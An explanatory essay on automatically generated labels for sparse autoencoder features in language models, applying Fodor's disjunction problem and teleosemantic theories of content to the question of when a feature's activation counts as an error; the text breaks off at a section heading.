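# The disjunction problem for automatically generated labels of neural network features

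## How features get their labels and what makes a label disjunctive

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the numerical units that neural networks use to turn inputs into outputs do. A large language model has far too many units for people to examine by hand, so since 2023 researchers have used other language models to label them. The labeling model reads texts on which a unit is active and writes a short description, such as "French text" or "names of chess openings". People then draw conclusions from these labels. For example, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a unit labeled "mentions issues related to food safety" whose activity correlated with lower restaurant ratings. Anyone who acts on that finding assumes that the unit responds to food safety and not to complaints in general.

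Such a description is a guess at what the activating texts have in common, so it rests on correlation. Philosophers of mind ran into a problem with the same idea in the 1980s, when they tried to explain how brain states come to be about things. It is called the "disjunction problem", after labels of the form "A or B".

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a unit inside a network that is active on some inputs and inactive on others. A single neuron can serve as a feature, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition,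 in which the network represents more things than it has neurons and gives each its own direction, meaning a distinct combination of activity across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, like this:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

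Here $x$ is the vector of the model's activations at one layer. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and the vector $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ hold the encoder's weights and constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The result $f$ has one entry per feature, which gives that feature's activity. The decoder uses its weights $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and constants $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to compute $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$, from $f$. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction.

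The vector $f$ is usually much longer than $x$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Their training loss is the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total activity in $f$. The penalty keeps the number of features active at once small (typically under 1% of them, according to Kim and colleagues). Neither term depends on what the features mean. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) starts from the observation that the SAEs that do best on reconstruction and sparsity are routinely polysemantic.

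### From activating texts to a label

Training produces numbered features without labels, so the labels have to be written afterwards. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, do this in three steps. First, they run the model over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and record where each feature is active. Next, they show 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, to an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70b) and ask it for a description. Finally, a scorer uses only the description to predict which snippets activate the feature. For one feature, the snippets included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer wrote a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or a reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

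A label depends on which snippets the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest activations tends to write a concise label that misses the weaker ones, while snippets from every tenth of the activity range can lead to a label too broad to be informative. The more recent *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two approaches, giving the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. The scorer then gets up to 50 activating texts and 50 random inactive ones, plus up to 50 harder cases in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. Two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, each write labels and test the other's.

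Kim and colleagues stress that SAE features come with no true explanation to check the label against, and that language models are at both ends of the labeling process. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats advice from 2024 to treat automated labels only as hypotheses about which concepts features might correspond to.

The word "feature" can make it unclear what such a hypothesis is about. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for interpretability researchers, quotes influential papers that use the word both for parts of a network, such as curve detectors in its early layers, and for properties of the input, such as a dog's snout. Philosophers call the internal state that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents the content. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues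 (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the distinction because it separates the question of what a network represents from which of its parts do the representing. If "feature" refers only to the vehicle, an SAE's features are candidate vehicles, and a label is a claim about the content of one of them.

### The horse and the cow at night

Suppose a certain state occurs in someone's head when she sees a horse, and one dark night it also occurs when she sees a cow through the window. We would naturally say she has mistaken a cow for a horse. But if a state represents whatever reliably causes it, she has made no mistake, because both horses and cows at night cause the state, so it represents "horse or cow at night", which correctly describes the animal she sees. As Boghossian puts it in *Naturalizing Content*, a case of a symbol "being applied falsely" becomes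 a case of a disjunctive symbol applied correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this problem to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. Landau and Keren (2026) apply it to machine learning in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, arguing that a measure of how activations vary with inputs does not explain why a state has one content and not another.

Practitioners define feature labelling on the same assumption. *SAGE* (2025), which has a language-model agent propose and test explanations in several rounds, aims to describe the input patterns that cause the feature to activate. By that standard, a label that left out the cows at night would be incomplete, and no feature could fire wrongly. That is fine for predicting when a feature fires, but someone who uses the label to learn what the network represents about its input also needs to know when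 that representation is false.

### Four situations behind one list

An explainer labels a feature from a list of texts that activate it. Sometimes the texts seem to fall into two groups, and the label takes the form "A or B". At least four different situations can produce such a label, and invented examples help distinguish them.

A feature might fire on the names of chess openings. If the snippets mention the Sicilian Defence, a tournament and a clock, the explainer may label the feature "text about board games". This label has full recall, since it covers every activating text, but poor precision, since it also covers articles about Monopoly, on which the feature does not fire. The explainer has made the label over-broad, so that it effectively means "chess openings or any other talk of board games". *SAEExplainer* (2026) found a real case on Neuronpedia, a public site that collects feature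 labels. The site's label described web development instructions, but texts written to fit it did not activate the feature. The new method's label described Dart, a programming language, and texts written to fit that label activated the feature strongly. Over-broad labels are common enough that *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) lists them among the known faults of labels made from activating examples, along with labels that miss a feature's effect on the output.

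A different feature fires on French and makes the model more likely to predict French words next. It also fires on Catalan when only a few words have appeared, and the model then predicts the next words badly. The label "French, or a few words of Catalan" fits every activation, but its second half is an error disjunct, meaning that it records a mistake as part of what the feature represents. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025), a dialogue between johnswentworth and Petersen, describes the same situation in an image generator that receives a blurred picture of a cow at night and sharpens it into a horse. They point out that a researcher who had found the network's true horse vector might dismiss it as polysemantic because it sometimes activates for cows.

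Some features really are polysemantic. If a feature fires on tide tables and on wedding vows and improves the model's predictions on both, "tide tables or wedding vows" is the correct label. Bricken and colleagues show with a toy calculation why training can favour such a unit. In their example, four kinds of input, A, B, C and D, are equally common, each has its own correct next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token correctly and assigns equal probability to three tokens on every other input, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on A and B, the model always divides its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The merged neuron has the lower loss even though A and B have nothing in common.

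The list of activating texts does not distinguish the vows case from the Catalan case. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method for features with several contents. It sorts strongly activating texts into a preset number of clusters by similarity and labels each cluster. If the French feature's strong activations included enough Catalan, the method could put the Catalan in its own cluster and label the mistake as a second concept. A reader who commented on the dialogue suggested looking at predictions instead. Suppose an observer's horse neuron fires at a dim shape. If the observer then expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and a torch reveals a cow, the observer was wrong.

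In the fourth situation, two properties always occur together in the data. Suppose every recipe in the corpus has the line "Serves 4" above its ingredients, and no other text does. A feature that fires on these pages might respond to recipes or to the line. Both labels cover the same texts, so more samples from the corpus can't show which is right. The SAE may also merge the two properties into one feature, even if the model represents them separately. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, an SAE with a limited number of features reduces its reconstruction error by representing concepts jointly when they often occur together.

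The same doubt applies to errors. Another reader of the dialogue noted that when an SAE's cat feature fires on raccoons, the confusion may come from the SAE's training loss, and the model's own cat detector may work correctly. Kim and colleagues sort failures by whether they come from the SAE or the explainer. One of their categories covers features that fire on inputs with no coherent pattern, and two others cover explanations that miss a shared pattern, but none covers a feature that has one content and sometimes fires in error.

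### When a label is informative

Labels can fit the same activations and still differ in how much they convey. The label "text" covers every activating input but excludes nothing. A bare list of the inputs on which the feature has fired excludes everything else, but no activation can count as a mistake, because each one is on the list by construction. A label is informative to the degree that it excludes inputs and allows the feature to be wrong. "French" does both, since it excludes Catalan and so makes every activation on Catalan an error. "French, or a few words of Catalan" excludes nearly as much, but it counts activations on those Catalan words as correct. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes the possibility of error in its definition of representation: a pattern of activity must carry information about something, the network must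 use that information, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting.

An informative label can be false. "French legal contracts" excludes more text than "French" does, and under that label every activation on a French newspaper would count as an error. A label containing "or" can also be informative. "Tide tables or wedding vows" excludes almost all text, and under that label an activation on a train timetable would be an error. But including an "or" requires a reason, and the activating texts alone do not provide one.

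### Three counterfactual questions

Williams and colleagues list several factors that might determine what a vector represents, including its relations to inputs, outputs and training examples. Each of these three relations suggests a counterfactual question.

One way to test a label is to change the input and check whether the feature fires. For example, someone can write a recipe without the line "Serves 4", or put that line at the top of a car manual. An article about Monopoly shows in the same way that the chess label is too broad. This test doesn't settle the Catalan case, because nobody disputes that the feature fires there.

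Researchers can test what a feature does by setting its activity to zero (ablation) or raising it artificially (steering). If the French feature fires on Catalan by mistake, ablating it there should improve the model's predictions, whereas ablating the polysemantic feature on wedding vows should harm them. Bricken and colleagues ask for an account of a feature's downstream effects that agrees with the account of when it fires. Sometimes the effects are easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a model produce words about reputation, although the inputs that activated it had no simple description.

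One test is whether the feature would have formed under different training. If the same network would form it when trained without Catalan but not when trained without French, its activity on Catalan looks like a by-product of something that formed for French. johnswentworth and Petersen use the heart as an analogy. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops has failed at it. Similarly, an interpretability researcher would ask what training optimised a vector to do, as well as what it does now. johnswentworth presents this as one way to allow for the possibility of error, without committing to it as the right one.

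## The argument that correlation cannot fix what a feature represents

Anyone who labels a feature from the texts that activate it assumes that the feature represents what it correlates with. The philosopher Fred Dretske published a precise version of this idea in 1981 as a theory of information, and Jerry Fodor later developed the disjunction problem as an objection to theories of this kind.

### Dretske's account of information

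A car's fuel gauge tells the driver that there is petrol in the tank. In Dretske (1983), *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the condition for this is that, given the reading, it is certain that some petrol is left. In general, a signal $r$ carries the information that a thing $s$ has the property $F$ when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

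Here $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows, so the second condition requires the signal to add to that knowledge. Dretske insists on a probability of 1 partly because, with a lower threshold, a signal could carry the information $F$ and the information $G$ without carrying the information "$F$ and $G$". If 0.9 were enough, for example, a signal could make $F$ and $G$ each 0.91 probable while the probability of "$F$ and $G$" was below 0.9.

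On Dretske's account, the dependence also has to be lawful. Suppose that all the spheres nearby happen to be plastic. A neural state that depends on shape then carries the information that an object is spherical, but not that it is plastic, because only an accident connects the two properties. Similarly, a feature could carry information about recipes and not about the line "Serves 4", even if the two always appear together in the corpus.

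Errors are harder to accommodate, because information in this sense cannot be false. If cows at night sometimes activate someone's horse state, the probability of a horse given that state is below 1, so the state doesn't carry the information that a horse is present, even when one is. It does carry the information "horse or cow at night", as well as weaker information such as "animal", just as a signal that something is a square carries the information that it is "a circle or a square". In the chapter after *Covariance II*, his chapter on Fodor, Robert Cummins summarises Dretske's 1981 proposal as saying that a state's content is the most specific information it carries, the piece nested in no other. The horse state's content is therefore the disjunction "horse or cow at night".

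Dretske's theory has two devices that might allow for false beliefs. The first is to hold some conditions fixed. For example, a voltmeter's spring could in principle behave like putty, but Dretske sets the probability of such possibilities to zero when working out what the voltmeter's reading conveys. He admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic. The second device is learning, through which a brain structure acquires the role of carrying a certain kind of information. A later occurrence of the structure that fails to carry such information is a false belief.

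Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, objected to both kinds of solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a state that only dogs cause in good light might represent "dog in good light". Or it might represent "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in bad light. His objection to the learning solution supposes that a student finishes training on dogs and then sees a fox, which causes the dog state. If the fox had appeared just before the training ended, it would have caused the same state, so the training fits "dog or fox" as well as "dog". Appealing to the teacher's intention that the student learn "dog" would explain the content of one mind by the content of another.

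### Fodor's argument in steps

By 1987 Fodor was using the argument against the "crude causal theory", his name for the view that a symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it.

1. A state represents whatever it correlates with best.
2. Horses activate the horse state, and cows at night sometimes do too.
3. "Horse" leaves out some of the activations. "Horse or cow at night" covers them all, so it correlates with the state better.
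4. Therefore the state represents "horse or cow at night".
5. The cow outside the window is a horse or a cow at night, so the state is correct about it.
6. Any other apparent error can join the disjunction in the same way, so the state can never be wrong.
7. A state that represents something can be wrong about it.
8. Therefore premise 1 is false.

One objection to step 3 is that most cows at night don't activate the state, so adding them might weaken the correlation. Cummins answers in *Covariance II* that one can always describe the case in more detail until the connection is reliable. For example, the second disjunct might become "cow forty metres away on a moonless night, seen through a dirty window". Some errors are reliable without the added detail. If a person systematically mistakes shrews for mice, shrews reliably cause that person's mouse state.

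The same reasoning implies that a state's failure to activate can never be an error. If some horses do not activate the state, it correlates best with the horses that do, and so represents only those. To avoid this, Fodor required that all instances of a property cause the symbol, at least under suitable conditions. He regarded that requirement as a deeper problem than the disjunction problem, since nobody recognises every horse. Similarly, if a network's French feature did not activate on French poetry, premise 1 would make it a "French prose" feature, and its failure to activate on a poem could not count as an error.

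An engineer may be more inclined to doubt premise 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* defends it with the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The representation's target is the paper and its content is "cat", so the representation is false because the target doesn't fit the content. If a representation applies to all cats and only to cats, applying it to paper is a mistake. On the correlational view, this mistake would be impossible because the content would expand to include the paper.

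However, one kind of meaning, which philosophers call natural meaning, doesn't allow for error. Smoke in a forest means fire, and if there is no fire, the smoke didn't mean fire. Anyone who wants a label to convey only natural meaning can reject premise 7.

An unexpected cause is not always an error. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think of dogs when no dog is present, and this is no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* therefore warns against treating the disjunction problem and the problem of false belief as the same problem seen from two sides. Fodor calls the broader phenomenon "robustness", which Lancaster University's teaching notes *Fodor* explain as the way a symbol for cows keeps meaning "cow" even when other things cause it. This matters for language models, which receive only words. A horse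 feature might fire on a sentence about saddles because saddles are relevant to horses. That sentence falls outside the label "horse", but the firing is not necessarily an error.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed his own solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Cows at night activate the horse state only because horses do and the cows look like horses in the dark. Horses don't need any help from cows. A person who learned to tell the two apart at night would stop having the horse state when looking at cows, but would still have it when looking at horses. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a state means "horse" if it meets three conditions:

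- It is a law that horses cause the state.
- If anything else causes the state, that connection depends on the connection with horses, and the connection with horses does not depend on it.
- The dependence holds at a single time, regardless of which connection came first.

The last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating is not a thought about food.

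If the theory worked, it would distinguish the French feature from the feature that fires on tide tables and wedding vows. The French feature's response to Catalan depends on its response to French, so its label would not include "Catalan". The other feature's responses to tide tables and wedding vows would not depend on each other, so its label would have to be "tide tables or wedding vows".

The main objection is that the asymmetry appears only if one imagines the right cases. Cummins makes this point with mice and shrews. Both animals have a mousey look, and the look causes the observer's mouse state. One could break the connection between mice and the look, between shrews and the look, or between the look and the mouse state.

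| Change | Do mice still cause the state? | Do shrews still cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| The look no longer causes the state | No | No |
| Shrews no longer have the look | Yes | No |
| Mice no longer have the look | No | Yes |

Fodor needs it to be true that if mice didn't cause the state, shrews wouldn't either, and he gets this from the first row but not the third. He also needs it to be false that if shrews didn't cause the state, mice wouldn't, and he gets this from the second row but not the first. He therefore has to use a different row for each claim. *Covariance II* concedes that a defender could stipulate this, but Cummins doubts that the stipulation would explain why the state means "mouse".

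Hilary Putnam raises a related difficulty in *A Theory of Reference*. Pictures of cats make people say "cat", and Fodor has to show that this effect depends on cats making people say "cat", but that the effect of cats does not depend on the effect of pictures. But pictures of cats might stop having this effect because most people no longer knew what cats looked like. Cats would then not make them say "cat" either, so the dependence would run both ways. It is easier to judge what would happen if "cat" referred to something else, but the theory was supposed to explain reference.

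Fodor could reply that laws connecting properties are more basic than counterfactuals, a view that Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes him as holding in 1990. On this view, someone can know that a law holds without knowing which counterfactuals it makes true. The reply protects the definition but makes it hard to use as a test, because a researcher studying a feature can find out what happens under various changes and still need to know which changes reveal the relevant law.

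Two further objections have close parallels in neural networks. Electrodes in the brain could presumably produce a person's dog state whether or not dogs ever caused it. If so, the state has a cause that doesn't depend on dogs, and the second condition fails. Steering similarly raises a feature's activity without any suitable input. The other objection concerns things that nobody can tell apart, such as jadeite and nephrite before chemists could distinguish them. Anything that stops one from causing the state also stops the other, so the dependence is symmetric. A short phrase that is correct in both French and Catalan raises the same problem, because the network receives the same input whichever language the phrase comes from.

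The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution is generally accepted. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero thought that attempts to explain content in physical terms had made important progress. Frances Egan replied in the comments that none of the available accounts picks out content as finely as mental representation requires. Another commenter, Eric Thomson, argued that information could be necessary for content without being sufficient. On that view, correlations are still part of the explanation, but it is an open question what else is needed.

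### The argument applied to neural networks

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, johnswentworth applies Fodor's argument to the search for features. He describes researchers looking for a vector that is active if and only if horses are involved. A vector that represents horses could fail this test because the network might mistake a cow for a horse or fail to notice a horse. The vector might therefore look polysemantic, and researchers might prefer a different one that tracked the presence of horses more closely.

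Petersen, the philosopher in the dialogue, gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also to pictures of an impersonator. That correlation alone supports the label "Halle Berry or a Halle Berry impersonator". Under this label the response to the impersonator is correct, although we would like to call it a mistake.

Petersen is less sure how to define a mistake for an artificial network. When an image classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, we call this an error because we wanted the classifier to find cats, but Petersen is looking for a standard that belongs to the system itself. If a language model writes that the earth is flat, the sentence is false, but the model may have predicted the next words of the text correctly. The remedy proposed in the dialogue is to appeal to functions, as teleosemantic theories do.

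One reader questioned whether networks contain anything like a horse vector. A network could recognise objects perfectly with units that each respond to a mixture, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the back leg of a tarantula, as long as it had enough of them in the right arrangement. A disjunctive label would then be correct for each unit. This possibility is hard to dismiss because, in a toy calculation by Bricken and colleagues, a neuron does better by responding to two unrelated inputs. The dialogue therefore shows what could go wrong if a network has a horse vector, but gives no evidence that networks have one.

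Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem against a claim about whole models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper, proposes that large models come to represent the world in similar ways because they all approximate the same underlying reality. The evidence comes from comparing models. Researchers calculate the similarity $K_f(x_i, x_j)$ between the activations of a model $f$ on every pair of inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, do the same for a second model $g$, and measure how well $K_f$ and $K_g$ agree. The agreement tends to increase as models get larger and better, even between models trained on different kinds of data.

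Landau and Keren object that this agreement doesn't determine what either model represents. Two models might both group cows at night with horses. Their similarities could match perfectly, and we still couldn't tell whether both represent "horse" and make the same mistake or both represent "horse or cow at night" and are correct.

Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 follow-up, which found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. Correcting for these removed much of the reported agreement, although some agreement on local structure remained. Landau and Keren take this as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but chance correlations are a different problem, which better statistics can remove. The correlation between a horse state and cows at night is real, so a larger sample would only confirm it.

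### From features to written labels

Neither the dialogue nor Landau and Keren discuss labels written by language models, so applying the argument to such labels is an inference from these two lines of work. Suppose an explainer proposes two labels for the French feature that also fires on short pieces of Catalan. The label "French" misses the Catalan activations, while "French, or a few words of Catalan" includes them and loses no precision if the feature fires on all such pieces. A scorer that judges labels by how well they predict activity should score the second higher. In effect, it applies premise 1 of Fodor's argument and rewards the explainer for including an error in the label.

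Premise 1 says that correlation is what makes a state represent something. A researcher labelling features can make the weaker assumption that correlation is evidence of what a feature represents, which Fodor's argument doesn't refute. If nine out of ten activations are on French text, "French" is a reasonable guess, but the activations alone don't explain why it is a better guess than the disjunction. The preference might come from the explainer, which may tend to produce short labels that name familiar categories. That tendency would give the right label for the French feature, but if it led the explainer to drop the rarer topic from the label of the feature that responds to tide tables and wedding vows, that label would be wrong.

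Several readers of the dialogue thought the problem was less serious than it seemed. One blamed the choice of labels, since a feature that fires on horses and on cows at night may fit "looks like a horse" perfectly and so make no error. This solution can work well when someone can define the resemblance without referring to the feature. For example, "text whose words so far would also be correct in French" covers many short pieces of Catalan without needing an "or". A researcher could test this label by checking whether the feature fires on Catalan openings that contain words French lacks. But "text that looks French to the model" is useless if the only evidence for the resemblance is that the feature fires.

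Even a well-defined resemblance doesn't explain why it should be the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same question about vision, where a dog causes a pattern on the retina and the pattern causes a brain state. The state correlates with both the dog and the pattern. Another reader of the dialogue, who wanted to rescue the correlational approach, pointed out that Santa Claus is also a problem for resemblance. Children believe in him because they misjudge what adults' statements are evidence for, not because they have seen something that physically resembles him. In such cases the child has learned the relevant kind of resemblance, possibly incorrectly.

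Another reply was that the error might lie in the SAE rather than the model. The reader who raised this added that a model might also correct its own errors. Its cat detector at one layer might respond to raccoons, but later layers might correct this, so that the model as a whole never confuses the two animals. The reader suggested training small models in which an imperfect detector is useful, for instance by giving them a noisy signal and rewarding a bias towards firing too often or too rarely. The experimenters would then have some idea which errors to expect.

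This reply makes automatic labels harder to interpret, but it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. "French, or a few words of Catalan" might describe an SAE feature perfectly even if the model has a separate direction that responds only to French. The SAE's training doesn't guarantee that its features match the model's own directions, so a label that is true of the SAE feature may be false of the model. And if the model's own direction also responds to Catalan, we still have to ask whether that response is an error.

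Another reader argued that interpretability is about what a network does, so a label only has to help predict its behaviour. On this view, if a model sometimes treats cows as horses, a description that includes the cows is more useful than one that leaves them out, and nobody has to decide which meaning is right. This amounts to rejecting premise 7 and treating a feature's activity as meaning something in the way that smoke means fire. It is a good reason to accept the disjunctive label for someone who only wants to know when the feature will activate.

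But a model's behaviour also includes what it does after the feature fires. In the invented French example, the feature makes French words more likely even when the text is Catalan. The label "French, or a few words of Catalan" predicts when the feature fires, but a reader might expect the model to continue a Catalan text in Catalan. With the label "French", the reader would have a better idea of how the model will continue, but wouldn't know that Catalan can activate the feature. To predict both, a description would have to include that the feature fires on some Catalan and that the model then continues as if the text were French. That description already contains the information needed to call the activation a mistake.

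## Teleosemantic theories and the tests they suggest

A theory of content that allows for error needs a standard that a state can fail to meet. In teleosemantic theories, this standard comes from biological functions, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. A state whose function is to indicate horses can fail by occurring when only a cow is there.

### How function makes error possible

The definition of "function" can't mention anyone's intentions, since the theory would then explain content in terms of other content. Most teleosemantic theories define function by history instead. A part's function is the effect that explains why natural selection favoured parts of its type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, because selection favoured earlier pineal glands for doing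 so. If a gland's function had to be something it can do now, no gland could malfunction. Parts can also lose functions. Penguins' flippers come from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function, so some philosophers count only recent selection.

Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, sums up the application to mental states in two steps. A state $R$ represents a situation $S$ if the mechanism behind $R$ has the function of producing $R$ when $S$ obtains. The mechanism has that function if selection favoured it because it produced $R$ when $S$ obtained. The two must also correlate, but only weakly:

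$$P(S \mid R) > P(S)$$

Dretske's 1981 theory of information required $S$ to have a probability of 1 given $R$. Here $R$ only has to make $S$ more likely, so a state can represent a predator even if most of its occurrences are false alarms, provided the true alarms are useful enough for selection to favour the mechanism.

Several teleosemantic theorists count learning as a kind of selection, so they can assign functions to states that humans presumably did not evolve, such as one for horses. Whether the training of an artificial network counts is a separate question. Suppose a girl on a farm learns to recognise horses, and the state persists because it helps her find the horses she has to feed. Years later, a cow causes the same state one night. "Horse or cow at night" fits all the activations, but cows played no part in explaining why she kept the state. Its function is therefore to indicate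 horses, and its activation by the cow is an error.

A teleosemantic theorist can also answer Fodor's point that a fox would have caused the student's dog state if one had appeared during training. On a historical theory, the state's function depends on which occurrences actually helped to preserve it, not on what would have caused it. But the girl's state also helped her by occurring when something horse-shaped was in the field, so its function could be to indicate horses or horse-shaped things. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem and usually discuss it using the example of frogs.

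### What the frog's state represents

A leopard frog flicks out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past at a suitable distance and speed. It cannot tell flies from bees or pellets. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, divides a successful catch into steps:

1. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision.
2. The speck projects an image onto the retina.
3. The nervous system responds with a state, X, whose physical features depend on the speck's position and velocity.
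4. X makes the frog turn its head and eject its tongue in a particular direction.
5. The tongue meets the speck.
6. The frog swallows the speck.
7. The speck turns out to be an insect.
8. The frog digests the insect and is more likely to survive and reproduce.

The main theories differ over which of these facts determines what X represents. When the frog snaps at a pellet that a researcher has rolled past it, it has made a mistake if X means "fly" or "food", but not if X means "small dark moving thing".

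In the 1980s Dretske added function to his theory of information. In the revised version, a state represents a condition if evolution or learning recruited the state to cause some movement because it indicated that condition. Indication still requires certainty, but only under suitable local conditions. For example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ring doorbells in the neighbourhood, but not once squirrels start ringing them too. Similarly, a state might indicate something while evolution or learning is recruiting it, and then misrepresent once conditions change.

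Dretske found a difficulty in the case of certain ocean bacteria that oxygen harms. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate local magnetic north, and selection would have favoured both functions. The frog's state X has the same problem, since it helped frogs catch flies by indicating small dark moving things. Dretske replied in 1986 that determinate content requires learning, because a creature that can always learn new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed list of signs that its state could represent instead. On that account, an innate state like X has no determinate content, so there is no definite answer about the pellet. Barry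 Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which fixes the list. Dretske later dropped the requirement, except for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

Ruth Millikan explains what a representation means by looking at its consumer, the system that uses it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers when there was danger, so the splash means danger. X's consumer is the frog's prey-catching system, which fed earlier frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed. Millikan calls the presence of food there a Normal condition, meaning one that explains how the consumer performed its function on the occasions that led selection to favour it. She capitalises the N because the term has nothing to do with how often the condition holds. X therefore means "frog food", and it misrepresents the pellet.

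Critics object that this makes contents too specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, and neither would a fly next to a hungry crow, so X might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Paul Pietroski's 1992 objection uses imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a state that responds to red, which they enjoy seeing, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a group of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts that the state means something like "fewer snorf this way". She argues that a state need not be about the property that causes it. For example, a tortoise can represent food even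 though it cannot see that something is nutritious.

Karen Neander instead looks at the system that produces the state. The frog's visual system has the function of responding to certain things by producing X. It has never been sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for that. X therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing", and the kimu's state means "red". The frog is right about the pellet, but frogs can still make mistakes. Those with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Neander argues that this content suits the science of vision, in which a visual system represents visible features before anything hidden.

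Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) begins with the tasks that a system performs and that evolution or learning has stabilised. One of the frog's tasks is to catch a fly at a particular place. X correlates with a fly being at that place, and this correlation directly explains how the frog succeeds. X also correlates, perhaps more closely, with a pattern of light on the retina, but that correlation explains the catch only because the pattern correlates with a fly. For Shea, the correlation that directly explains success determines content, so X represents something "flyish" at that location. "Flyish" is his loose term for flying insects, other flying invertebrates and flying nutritious objects. A pellet is none of these, so X is false when a pellet triggers it.

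Shea's theory contradicts the premise that a state represents whatever it correlates with best. X correlates better with small dark moving things than with flies, but that doesn't make them its content. The candidates for X's content are the things it correlates with, and X represents the one that explains the frog's success.

### Selection for and selection of

Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the state that makes a frog snap represents flies or small dark moving things. Suppose that in the frog's habitat all flies are small dark moving things, and vice versa. If snapping at flies helped frogs survive, so did snapping at small dark moving things. One can describe the mechanism's function either way, and if the state's content depends on which description someone picks, the theory has not explained that content.

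The usual reply comes from a distinction that Elliott Sober illustrated in 1984 with a child's toy. In Artiga's retelling, the toy is a cylinder divided into three levels by two layers with holes, and the upper layer has larger holes. Someone puts in small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls, and shakes the toy. The red balls fall to the bottom, the blue ones stop in the middle, and the yellow ones stay at the top.

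Every ball at the bottom is both small and red, so there has been selection of small balls and of red balls. But the balls fell because they were small, and their colour made no difference, so there has been selection for smallness but not for redness. Properties that always occur together can still differ in what they cause, which is why there was selection for hearts' pumping but not for their thumping.

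Adding two more balls can show which property mattered. A small yellow ball falls to the bottom, while a large red ball stays at the top, so changing the size affects where the ball ends up but changing the colour does not. The counterfactual test is to vary one property while holding the other fixed and see whether the outcome changes.

### Applying the test to the frog

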